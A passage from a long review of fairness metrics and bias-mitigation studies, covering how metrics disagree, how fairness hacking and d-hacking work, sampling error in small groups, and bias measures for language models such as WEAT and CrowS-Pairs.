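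The results were also more mixed when *Software Fairness Dilemma* divided people into four groups by two attributes at once, such as race and sex. It tested seven methods on 12 tasks, giving 84 cases. The true positive rate of the least favoured group rose in 43 cases and fell in four, while that of the most favoured group rose in 16 and fell in 39. The second most favoured group's rate rose in 19 cases and fell in 23, so whether its members gained or lost depended on the method and the task.

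Tomar measured how often an improvement for a whole group comes with harm to a smaller one. In 31,154 cases, a method narrowed a gap between races or sexes by at least one point. In 69.9% of them, the corresponding gap between groups defined by both race and sex widened, or accuracy fell for the worst-off of those groups. But results for small groups are noisy. When Tomar compared two runs of the ordinary model that differed only in their random seed, 55.0% of cases met the same criteria for harm.

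Most of the excess came from equalized odds thresholds, which failed the test in 94.2% of cases. The worst-off group's accuracy fell by 13.3 points, the same as for the whole population, and Tomar concludes that the method levels everyone down. Few auditors would recommend a model that had lost so much accuracy. Among the 1.7% of cases where the thresholds lowered accuracy by less than about one point, the failure rate was 61.7%, which is too close to 55.0% to distinguish from chance.

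## Do different metrics favour different mitigation methods?

Among the lender's versions, version 1 does best by statistical parity difference, but versions 2 and 3 do best by equal opportunity difference. Chen and colleagues tested how often the ranking of real methods changes with the metric in the comparison of 17 methods mentioned earlier.

The five datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and a US survey of medical spending, with between 1,000 and 45,222 records each. Three of them have two protected attributes, which makes eight tasks in total. The seven models were logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One method didn't work with two of the datasets, so there are 938 combinations instead of 952.

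The table shows the share of combinations in which mitigation significantly improved each of four fairness metrics.

| Fairness metric | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 59% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 52% |
| Average odds difference | 50% |
| Error rate difference | 24% |

In at least 35% of the combinations, a study would have reported a significant improvement if it used statistical parity difference but not if it used error rate difference.

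### The best method by one metric can be the worst by another

Chen and colleagues also ranked the methods within each of the 56 task-model pairs and averaged the ranks. The table shows six of the 17 methods. A rank of 1 is best, and for the two performance metrics it means the smallest loss.

| Method | Statistical parity | Average odds | Equal opportunity | Error rate | Accuracy | Macro-recall |
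|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Reweighing | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Fairway | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Reject option classification, targeting equal opportunity | 11 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, weighted target | 14 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Learning Fair Representation rewrites people's features to obscure the protected attribute. It has the best average rank of all 17 methods for statistical parity difference and the worst for error rate difference. Calibrated equalized odds changes some of the model's decisions to bring error rates closer together. With its weighted target, it shows nearly the opposite pattern, ranking last on the first three fairness metrics and tying for first on error rate difference.

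The ranks of other methods depend less on the metric. Equalized odds post-processing has an average rank between 4 and 6 on all four fairness metrics, so a researcher would probably judge it favourably whichever metric they used.

Learning Fair Representation also reduced performance the most, with large losses in 89% of the cases Chen and colleagues measured. Its record may be mixed because its models lose so much information that they come close to giving everyone the same decision, which closes every gap except the one in error rates. Selection rates for each group would settle this, but the study doesn't report them.

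Which method does best also depends on the dataset. Optimized Pre-processing had the best balance of fairness and performance in 77% of comparisons on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but it never had the best balance on Adult or German Credit.

### Which metrics change together

Chen and colleagues then checked whether methods that improve one metric also tend to improve another. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics rank all the changes in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The number in brackets is how many of the 56 task and model pairs showed the same pattern individually.

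| | Average odds | Equal opportunity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.87 (55) | 0.69 (34) | −0.15 (10) |
| Average odds | | 0.91 (56) | −0.22 (8) |
| Equal opportunity | | | −0.26 (16) |

The correlation of 0.91 arises partly because average odds difference includes the true positive rate gap. The correlation of 0.87 is more informative, since equal selection rates and equal odds generally conflict when base rates differ. Most of the original models presumably favoured one group on both measures, so a method that moved approvals towards the other group narrowed both gaps.

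The negative correlations for error rate difference are weak and don't hold in most of the individual pairs, so it is better described as unpredictable from the other three metrics than as moving opposite to them.

The loan example helps explain why. Version 2 narrows the lender's error rate difference from −4 points to −2 only because the lender makes 20 more mistakes about group B, which started with the lower error rate. If B had started with the higher error rate, the same 20 mistakes would have widened it. The effect of extra approvals on this metric therefore depends on which group the model already judged less accurately.

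### The performance metric matters as well

Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations, more than any of the other ten performance metrics. The metric that fell least often did so in 42%, and the average was 53%. A researcher who wants to show that mitigation does little harm to performance could therefore choose a metric that falls less often.

Reject option classification, when it targets equal opportunity, has an average rank of 2 on macro-recall and 11 on accuracy. Macro-recall is another name for balanced accuracy, which can differ from accuracy when one class is rare. In the Bank Marketing data, only 12.7% of people have the favourable label, so correctly identifying a few more of them raises macro-recall noticeably, even if accuracy falls because the extra false positives outnumber them.

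Performance metrics are no better as substitutes for each other than fairness metrics are. Of the 55 possible pairs, only three had the same relationship in all 56 combinations of task and model.

### Fairea: comparing a method with random refusals

A method can score well on fairness simply by making the model worse. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a benchmarking method from 2021 that compares each mitigated model with a deliberately crude alternative. Fairea creates this alternative by replacing a random share of the original model's predictions with the more common class in the data. The share rises from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

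Most of the lender's applicants would not repay, so Fairea would replace its decisions with refusals.

| Decisions replaced | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Error rate difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22 points | −10 points | −4 points | 82% |
| Half | −11 points | −5 points | −12 points | 71% |
| All | 0 | 0 | −20 points | 60% |

Random refusals shrink the first two gaps as they lower accuracy, which gives a line of crude trade-offs that a mitigation method should beat. Version 2 of the lender's mitigation has a statistical parity difference of −14 points and an accuracy of 81%. Random refusals that narrowed the gap to the same size would leave accuracy at 74%, so version 2 counts as a good trade-off under Fairea. A method that narrowed the gap but fell below the line would count as a poor trade-off. Fairea has three more categories,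 for methods that improve both fairness and performance ("win-win"), worsen both ("lose-lose"), or improve performance while widening the gap.

Error rate difference doesn't fit this scheme. When the lender refuses everyone, its error rate in each group is that group's base rate, so the gap grows to −20 points while accuracy falls. Random refusals therefore worsen both fairness and accuracy, which leaves no trade-off to use as a baseline. For this reason, Chen and colleagues left the metric out of their trade-off analysis. It was the fairness metric that improved least often, but even without it, 25% of the results were lose-lose.

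Reweighing did best by these categories, with a win-win or a good trade-off in 77% of cases. Fairea can also measure how far a good trade-off lies from the baseline, and this score favoured a different method. Fairway was best or tied for best most often, in 30% of comparisons, compared with 13% for reweighing.

The baseline is also easy to beat. If version 1 had closed the lender's selection rate gap with an accuracy of 61%, it would still have counted as a good trade-off under Fairea, because refusing everyone is right 60% of the time. The group thresholds that Cruz and Hardt used are harder to beat, since they lose as little accuracy as possible for a given gap.

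### Are most of the metrics redundant?

Some researchers argue that reporting many metrics is unnecessary because most measure the same thing. *Fair Enough* tested this on 30 metrics from AIF360, 26 that evaluate a model's predictions and four that describe the data. On each of seven datasets, the study trained logistic regression alone, with reweighing, and with the in-processing method Meta Fair Classifier, repeating each 25 times. It then grouped metrics whose values rose and fell together.

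The 26 prediction metrics formed seven groups and the four data metrics formed three, so reporting one metric from each group would mean ten metrics instead of 30. The study also suggests reducing this to eight by dropping two groups, both based on inequality between individuals, because their values hardly changed regardless of the data or method.

The largest group of metrics has eight members, including statistical parity difference, the disparate impact ratio, the signed average odds difference, and the gaps in true and false positive rates. Error rate difference is in a second group. Metrics in a third group compare false discovery rates. The gap in false discovery rates equals the gap in precision with the opposite sign.

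So even if studies used fewer metrics, they would still need more than one. The results for COMPAS, with the favourable outcome counted as positive, show what a study would miss if it reported only the largest group.

| COMPAS, median over 25 runs | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.264 | −0.049 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.273 | −0.004 |
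| Error rate difference | −0.033 | −0.016 |
| False discovery rate difference | 0.040 | 0.138 |

Reweighing nearly eliminated the first two gaps but more than tripled the gap in false discovery rates, as expected when base rates differ.

*Fair Enough* also classified each dataset as fair or unfair, using AIF360's limits of −0.1 to 0.1 for differences and 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios. Statistical parity difference and error rate difference gave different results on four of the seven datasets. Even statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio gave different results on one, because the limits for differences and ratios are not equivalent.

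The seven groups of metrics are less reliable than the short list suggests. One contains only the overall selection rate, which doesn't compare groups of people. The study treats zero as its ideal value, so any model that approves more than 10% of people counts as unfair. The table of verdicts also lists German Credit as fair by the true positive rate gap and unfair by the false negative rate gap, which is an error because the two gaps are the same number with opposite signs.

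The signed and unsigned versions of average odds difference also fell into different groups, perhaps because some methods reversed the direction of the gap. Chen and colleagues used only unsigned metrics, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021), in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, instead let the number of metrics to keep depend on the data, the model and how closely a representative metric has to match the others. They trained 1,000 models at a time on random mixtures of the training data, varying how many examples came from each combination of group and label, which produced models with many different levels of unfairness. They calculated 16 metrics for each model, correlated the metrics, and repeated the procedure 30 times.

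A user of their tool chooses a minimum correlation. The tool then picks a metric at random, groups it with every metric that correlates with it strongly enough, and repeats this with the remaining metrics. It runs the whole procedure several times and keeps the result with the fewest groups. Raising the minimum correlation generally produces more groups. Neural networks also needed a larger number of representative metrics than simpler models such as logistic regression, because their metrics were less closely correlated. A list of metrics chosen for one model may therefore be too short for another.

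Anahideh and colleagues also used a mitigation method to target one representative metric at a time. Metrics in the same group generally improved along with that metric, while others could get worse. On German Credit, equalized odds and predictive parity had a correlation of 0.02, and reducing the equalized odds gap made the precision gap larger.

Two of their claims need more caution. They argue that if a metric has a correlation of at least 0.5 with its representative, it will improve by at least half as much as the representative does. But correlation measures how consistently two metrics move together, and even perfectly correlated metrics can change by very different amounts. They also report that mitigating equal opportunity, the gap in true positive rates, worsens the gap in false negative rates. These gaps are always equal in size, because the false negative rate is 100% minus the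 true positive rate. The apparent conflict probably comes from keeping the sign of one gap and dropping the sign of the other.

Their sample may also include many models that nobody would use. They rejected models with an accuracy below 50%, but on the Adult data a model that predicts a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate.

### Does it help to target a different metric?

A more direct way to test whether two metrics are interchangeable is to optimise a model for one and measure it on the other. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) did this with neural networks in *FairFLRep*. Their method finds the weights in a trained network that seem to contribute most to unequal treatment, then searches for new values that reduce a chosen fairness metric. They tried four targets and ran each 30 times.

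In one set of experiments, networks classified faces as male or female, and the protected attribute was race or age. Three image datasets and two network designs gave six comparisons. The table compares a repair that targeted the metric used for evaluation with a repair that targeted a different one.

| Target of the repair | Metric used for judging | Better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Disparate impact | 0 / 6 / 0 |
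| Disparate impact | Statistical parity | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Statistical parity | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | 0 / 4 / 2 |
| Equal opportunity | False positive rate | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| False positive rate | Equal opportunity | 0 / 1 / 5 |

Whether the repair targeted statistical parity or disparate impact made no significant difference. The choice between equal opportunity and false positive rates did matter, as repairs that targeted false positive rates were worse on equal opportunity in five of the six comparisons.

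In three comparisons, repairing networks for equal opportunity reduced the statistical parity difference more than repairing them for statistical parity did. This can happen because the search doesn't necessarily find the best possible weights, and a repair that works on one set of images may work less well on new ones. However, the networks repaired for equal opportunity were less accurate than those repaired for statistical parity in two of the six comparisons.

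Openja and colleagues define equal opportunity by true positive rates but later describe it as also covering false positives. If their calculation did include both, the metric would have a built-in advantage over one that uses false positives alone. Among their tabular datasets, repairs for equal opportunity also seemed to reduce the false positive rate gap on COMPAS and the medical survey, but the two metrics diverged on Adult and a dataset of students' grades.

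### Combining methods

Since methods have different strengths, using several together might satisfy more metrics. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested methods singly and in combination, with seven types of model. They measured the gaps between groups defined by both race and gender, using demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) and equalized odds.

On artificial data designed to contain particular kinds of bias, combinations of mitigation methods reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.018 for single methods. The results were much worse on real records from 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat, where the task was to predict a stroke within two years.

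| Stroke prediction | Single methods | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs that reduced the demographic parity gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the equalized odds gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in the demographic parity gap | +0.061 | +0.159 |

Most runs failed to reduce either gap, and combinations of methods left both gaps wider on average than single methods did. These success rates are far lower than those of Chen and colleagues, even though a run didn't need a statistically significant improvement to count as a success. One reason may be that the test patients came from different states and later years than the training patients and had strokes about twice as often (14.8% versus 7.1%).

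A study with only one metric would have missed some of the successes. Reweighing substantially reduced the equalized odds gap of a support vector machine, while its demographic parity gap stayed at 0.037. The ranking of the best combinations also depended on the metric. A random forest with reweighing and a group-balanced ensemble had a demographic parity gap of 0.012 and an equalized odds gap of 0.014. Adding a third method, which adjusts the decision threshold, lowered the demographic parity gap to 0.006 but raised the equalized odds gap to 0.018.

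That last reversal is too small to guide a choice. The test data include 679 Black patients, so if their stroke rate matched the overall rate, there would be about 50 strokes among Black men and 50 among Black women. Detecting one more or one fewer stroke in either group would then change its true positive rate by about 0.02, several times the 0.004 difference between the two combinations. Souligne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may become harder to interpret as the groups get smaller.

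### Which metrics can stand in for each other?

For ranking general-purpose methods, a few substitutions are reasonable. Others would hide differences that appeared repeatedly in these experiments.

| Pair | Main evidence | Can one replace the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference and disparate impact ratio | Tied in all six repair comparisons | Usually, but fixed thresholds can give different verdicts |
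| Average odds and equal opportunity | Correlation of 0.91, positive in all 56 cases | Usually for ranking, but equal opportunity omits false positives |
| Statistical parity and average odds | Correlation of 0.87, positive in 55 of 56 cases | Only as a rough guide |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | Correlation of 0.69, consistent in 34 of 56 cases | No |
| Equal opportunity and false positive rate gap | Repairs for false positive rates did worse on equal opportunity in five of six comparisons | No |
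| Error rate difference and any of the first three | Weak negative correlations | No |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | Correlation of 0.02 on German Credit | No |

Statistical parity and average odds are only a rough guide to each other because a high correlation across many methods can break down for a method that targets one of them. When reject option classification targeted statistical parity in Chen and colleagues' study, 1.3% of its results were lose-lose (worse on both fairness and accuracy) if fairness was measured by statistical parity, but 22.6% were lose-lose if it was measured by average odds. When the method targeted average odds, the figures were 17.3% by average odds and 32.0% by statistical parity. One metric is therefore least reliable as a substitute for another when the method being judged optimises it, which is also when authors are most likely to report it.

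The evidence for all these substitutions comes from a narrow range of data. Chen and colleagues, *Fair Enough*, and Anahideh and colleagues all used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing, so their agreement partly reflects shared data. Four of the seven datasets in *Fair Enough* have about 1,000 records or fewer, and the smallest has 297. The face images and hospital records widen the range, but no one has yet repeated Chen and colleagues' full comparison on data like these. Anyone working with a new dataset can calculate the correlations between metrics for their own models before deciding which metrics to leave out.

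## Selective reporting and scores that change with the analysis

A study can calculate a fairness metric correctly and still mislead readers by reporting only some of its results. One of the models that Narla tested predicts which farm businesses will default on a loan. Before mitigation, it predicted default 0.65 times as often for partnerships as for corporations, and mitigation brought this ratio to 1.04, close to equality. A reader who saw only this ratio would think the mitigation had worked, but the gap between the business types with the highest and lowest predicted default rates grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. After mitigation, the model predicted default for 16% to 19% of businesses of each type, up from about 2%, although only 5% of the businesses defaulted.

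### Searching across metrics or across groups

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how someone could deliberately choose an analysis that gives the fairness result they want. The name comes from *p-hacking*, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Inter-metric* fairness hacking means trying different metrics on the same groups until one gives the desired result. *Intra-metric* fairness hacking means keeping the same metric and adding or dropping protected attributes. The desired result may be that a model discriminates or that it doesn't, so a company and its critics could both do this with the same data.

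Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated the search across attributes by simulating 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. Their imaginary model was right 75% of the time, whatever a person's attributes, but error rates still differ by chance between random halves of 100 people. By a standard calculation, about 50 of the 1,000 attributes should show a difference of more than 17 percentage points. A critic could pick one of those as evidence of discrimination, and the model's owner could pick an attribute with no gap.

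A multiple-comparison correction guards against chance findings by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 attributes, a gap would have to exceed about 35 points to count as significant.

Meding and Hagendorff then used real data from the US medical spending survey. They trained a logistic regression model to predict how much care patients would use, and compared groups on 134 attributes. The table shows their results for race.

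| Metric | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to +9.3 |
| Error rate difference | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to +0.4 |
| Statistical parity difference | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant before the correction, but only the statistical parity difference is significant after it. (The paper's text says that the error rate difference is the one that survives, which contradicts its own table.)

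The correction can also help someone hide a disparity. Here, a 12-point gap in true positive rates between racial groups stops being significant only because the analysis included 133 other attributes, such as being widowed. An auditor who had planned to examine only race would have no reason to correct for the others.

Searching across metrics is harder to prevent. In the same data, four of 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people. For widowhood, two pointed one way and ten the other. A multiple-comparison correction removes differences that could be due to chance, but metrics mostly disagree because they measure different things. With a million applicants and the same rates, the invented lender would still have gaps of −22 points in selection rates and −4 points in error rates.

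In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the model's accuracy 70 points lower for one group than for the other. Several metrics showed a significant bias, but statistical parity difference and average odds difference did not. To see how this can happen, suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a lender correctly classifies 90% of repayers and 90% of defaulters in one group, but only 20% of each in the other. The lender approves half of each group, so the statistical parity difference is zero. The average odds difference is also zero because it averages the signed gaps in true positive rates (−70 points) and false positive rates (+70 points), which cancel out. Collecting more data would make both estimates more precise, but they would still be close to zero.

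### Selection without intent

Selective reporting can happen without dishonesty. Meding and Hagendorff illustrate it with the COMPAS dispute, but they say they can't claim that either side did it intentionally. An author who rechecks the code only after a disappointing result is already selecting results.

Comparisons of mitigation methods also leave room for selective reporting. An earlier benchmark tested seven in-processing methods under one common training setup, to treat them equally, and ranked a method called HSIC first. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran the methods with different batch sizes, learning rates and network designs. On the Adult data, two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some of these settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while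 two that had looked unremarkable achieved good fairness scores.

When Ganesh and colleagues compared only the best models that each method could produce, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. Researchers who propose a new method usually know best how to tune it, and may spend less time tuning the methods they compare it with. The new method could then score higher even if it is no better.

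*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites several studies in which fairness scores changed considerably when researchers changed only the random seed, the number that determines such things as a network's starting weights. In one of these studies, on clinical texts, mitigation methods brought no statistically significant improvement once the researchers accounted for this randomness.

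### One model, 28 evaluations

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, kept the metric fixed and varied the rest of the analysis. Their approach, *multiverse analysis*, comes from psychology. The analyst lists the decisions that could have gone differently, runs the analysis for every combination, and looks at the range of results. The task was to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. The metric was Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate, and runs from 0 to 1.

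Nine design decisions, such as the type of model and the cutoff for a positive prediction, gave 61,440 combinations. Their fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19). These were different models, though, so some variation was expected.

In the second part of the study, Simson and colleagues kept each model and its predictions fixed and varied only the evaluation. They either compared all racial groups separately or merged everyone outside the largest group, and either kept or removed certain small groups. They also tested on different sets of people, such as only US citizens or only residents of Los Angeles. This gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.51% of the models, the lowest and highest scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% they were 0 and 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and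 a perfect 0 under another.

Not all 28 evaluations are defensible. Simson and colleagues included the removal of small groups because published studies do it, but they strongly advise against it. Tiny groups probably also account for much of the spread. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If only one member of a group in the test data has a positive outcome, that group's true positive rate must be 0% or 100%, which can push the score close to 1. Merging the groups hides this problem. The experiment shows how far a selective analyst could move the score on this dataset, but honest analysts would probably disagree by much less.

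### Models that pass a test by luck

The same thing can happen when a developer chooses between models. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or *d-hacking*, for picking a model because it has a good fairness score on a particular sample when the score will not hold for new people. Like fairness hacking, it can be deliberate or accidental. The lowest of several noisy measurements is usually too low. If ten models all had a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the lowest measured gap would average about 5.4 points.

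Black and colleagues trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They did this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
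| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest gap on average, but a developer who used only that split would have chosen it as the fairest. Similarly, on the German Credit data, logistic regression's gap averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 on its best split. That example is weaker because the four models' averages were all between 8.1 and 9.2 points.

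A second experiment tested models on people from a different place. It trained models on mortgage applications from the county that includes Boston and tested them on a more rural area nearby. It also trained models to predict income in California and tested them in Tennessee. The gap widened for all eight models. In the mortgage data, logistic regression's gap grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. In the income data, the support vector machine had the smallest gap in California (3.3 points) but only the third smallest in Tennessee (11.5 points). Changes in the rankings aren't surprising, since some models were nearly tied originally, but the wider gaps are harder to dismiss.

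### Sampling error in small groups

It is easy to estimate how far chance can move a metric. Suppose the lender tests its original model on a sample with 300 repayers from group A and only 30 from group B. It approves 240 of the 300 (80%) and 21 of the 30 (70%), so the equal opportunity difference is −10 points, as before. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates *p* in groups of size *n* is:

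(*p*_B − *p*_A) ± 1.96 × √[*p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B + *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A]

= −0.10 ± 1.96 × √[0.7 × 0.3/30 + 0.8 × 0.2/300] = −0.10 ± 0.17

The interval runs from −27 to +7 points, so the sample is consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for group B's repayers to a modest advantage. The table shows that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group.

| Repayers tested in A | Repayers tested in B | 95% interval for a gap of −10 points |
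|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | −27.0 to +7.0 |
| 3,000 | 30 | −26.5 to +6.5 |
| 300 | 300 | −16.9 to −3.1 |

Testing ten times as many people from A hardly narrows the interval. This metric also uses only repayers, so the number of people from B who count toward it is smaller than a paper's description of its data may suggest. At B's base rate of 30%, a test set needs 100 applicants from B to contain 30 repayers.

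The formula is less reliable for small samples. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use it for statistical parity only if each group has at least 30 people with each decision. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and then updates on the data. The lender refused only nine of the group B repayers in its test, so by the same rule it would need the Bayesian method, which gives an interval of about −28 to +4 points.

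Some groups are so small that even the worst possible result would not be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before a test could show that it is at a disadvantage. If 35 people each have a 90% chance of refusal, all of them will be refused about 2.5% of the time by chance. A finding of "no significant disparity" therefore means very little for a group of 20.

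Uncertainty matters most when a metric is close to a pass mark. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, test data and decision threshold fixed and changed only the numerical settings used to run the model. In one audit, a language model predicted who was employed, with a limit of 0.05 on the gaps between men and women. At full precision, its statistical parity difference was 0.057, which failed. A faster setup with 8-bit numbers gave 0.042, which passed. The faster version had selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the original, it failed.

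Such changes of verdict were uncommon. When Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic and kept the model's weights the same, no verdict changed under the tests they had planned in advance. At the decision thresholds they had fixed beforehand, every pass-or-fail verdict that did change had a sampling interval that included the limit, so the sample couldn't settle whether the model should pass, whichever computer ran it.

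### One method in eight settings

Small groups also explain most of the odd results in Narla's study. Narla tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses a separate threshold for each group, in eight settings, including criminal justice, law school, consumer lending and healthcare. The method reduced the statistical parity difference in nine of the 14 combinations of model and setting where it was initially above 0.2, but increased it in three of the four where it was initially below 0.05.

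In each of the five high-disparity cases where the gap grew, one change to the analysis reversed the result. Folktables contains US census data on income.

| Case | Gap before and after, as first measured | Change to the analysis | Gap before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | Groups of 30 or more only | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | Groups of 30 or more only | 0.202 → 0.163 |
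| Folktables, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | Groups of 30 or more only | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | Groups of 30 or more only | 0.302 → 0.078 |
| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | Thresholds chosen on held-out data | 0.235 → 0.007 |

The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the metric compared the two groups with the most different rates. A single prediction could therefore move one group's rate from 0% to 100%. Another COMPAS model had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible score, which fell to 0.296 without those eight people.

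The student case has a different cause. The random forest had fitted its training data perfectly, so its scores for those students were a poor guide to its scores for new ones, and thresholds based on the training scores did not transfer to new students. Narla fixed this by choosing the thresholds on a quarter of the training data that the model had not seen. For the other two model types, this method gave smaller improvements than the original one in all four cases tested.

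These counts are less reliable than they look. Two of the eight settings use the same law school data, and counting it once changes nine of 14 to either six of 11 or seven of 12. The four near-fair cases come from only two datasets, and their gaps widened only slightly. One gap rose from 0.018 to 0.019, and the largest increase, for the farm-loan model, was from 0.009 to 0.031. A gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink, so small random changes will often widen it. Checking the initial gap before applying a mitigation method is sensible, but the study is weak evidence for a particular cutoff.

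### What the countermeasures leave open

Stating the metrics, attributes and groups before the analysis makes it harder to search for a favourable result. Meding and Hagendorff recommend justifying these choices in advance, ideally by registering the study, and Black and colleagues suggest that developers record every analysis they run. But researchers have published results on Adult and COMPAS for years, so an author can often guess which metric will look good before registering a study. Choosing a metric early also doesn't make it suitable. As a practical compromise, Zhang and Chu label each analysis as planned before any run, planned after seeing some results, or exploratory.

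Another option is to report more results, but Meding and Hagendorff are ambivalent about this. They worry that a long list of contradictory metrics will make fairness seem relative, and they want authors who report every metric to explain why they set some aside. A multiverse analysis has a similar weakness, since someone still has to decide which alternatives to include. Simson and colleagues also warn that people could use it to find the most flattering evaluation. It takes little compute for a finished model, because none of the 28 evaluations required retraining.

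Confidence intervals show how much a result depends on who happened to be in the test data. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of mitigation methods for a vendor's early-warning system, calculated 216 of them by resampling its test records 5,000 times. It kept the methods' learned settings fixed, so the intervals don't include variation from retraining. They also don't account for wrong labels or a poorly chosen metric, and with enough data even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

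Black and colleagues argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should face the kind of statistical scrutiny that US courts already apply to plaintiffs. To support such a claim, the whole interval for the gap should lie within the acceptable range. People tend to check only whether the interval includes zero, which a small enough sample almost guarantees. If the lender's limit were 10 points either way, its interval of −27 to +7 would not support a claim of fairness, even though the gap is not significant.

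A minimum group size, Narla's remedy, is harder to judge because it resembles the practice that Simson and colleagues warn against. Removing groups with fewer than 30 test records eliminated much of the noise in Narla's results, but it excluded eight people in COMPAS and 30 in Folktables, and nobody knows how the models treat those groups. Setting the minimum beforehand stops an analyst from dropping inconvenient groups, but only more data can show whether the models treat a small group fairly.

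Held-out data and repeated splits can expose models that did well by luck, as with logistic regression in Boston. But these checks can't show how a model will perform in Tennessee if all the data come from California. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could test models on data that developers have never seen. With enough attempts, developers can gradually fit their models even to a hidden test set, so the regulator would have to keep replacing it.

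## Choosing a bias measure for language models

An evaluator can count a loan model's approvals and refusals, but a language model produces text, often with no applicants, no decision and no true outcome to compare it with. The groups may appear only as words in a prompt, such as "a 78-year-old" or "a Muslim man". The same model may write job adverts, summarise medical notes and answer history questions, and a bias in one task may not appear in the others. The group metrics for classifiers still work when a language model makes yes-or-no predictions about people, as in Zhang and Chu's audit of employment predictions.

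Free-text answers also need a judge to score them. The system in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) writes open-ended questions, uses a language model to score the answers for bias, and rewrites the questions to provoke more biased answers. People then check the questions that go into the final benchmark. The scores depend on the judging model, which may itself be biased. They also don't measure how often ordinary users get biased answers, because the system picks questions that provoke them.

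Most bias measures avoid free text in one of two ways. *Internal* (or intrinsic) measures use associations or probabilities inside the model. *Task-based* (or extrinsic) measures compare the model's errors on a task with right answers.

### Word associations and sentence likelihoods

The best-known internal measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. To test for a link between gender and careers, WEAT first calculates an association for each career word and each family word:

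association of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

It then adds up the associations of the career words and subtracts those of the family words. Suppose "salary" has an average similarity of 0.5 to male words and 0.3 to female words, and "wedding" has 0.3 and 0.5. Their associations are +0.2 and −0.2, so if these are the only two words, the result is 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an effect size, which is zero when career and family words have the same average association.

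CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use whole sentences. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as "The old man forgot his password" and "The young man forgot his password". The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50%. A model that chose at random would also score 50%. To detect this, StereoSet adds a meaningless option to each item and separately reports how often the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful one.

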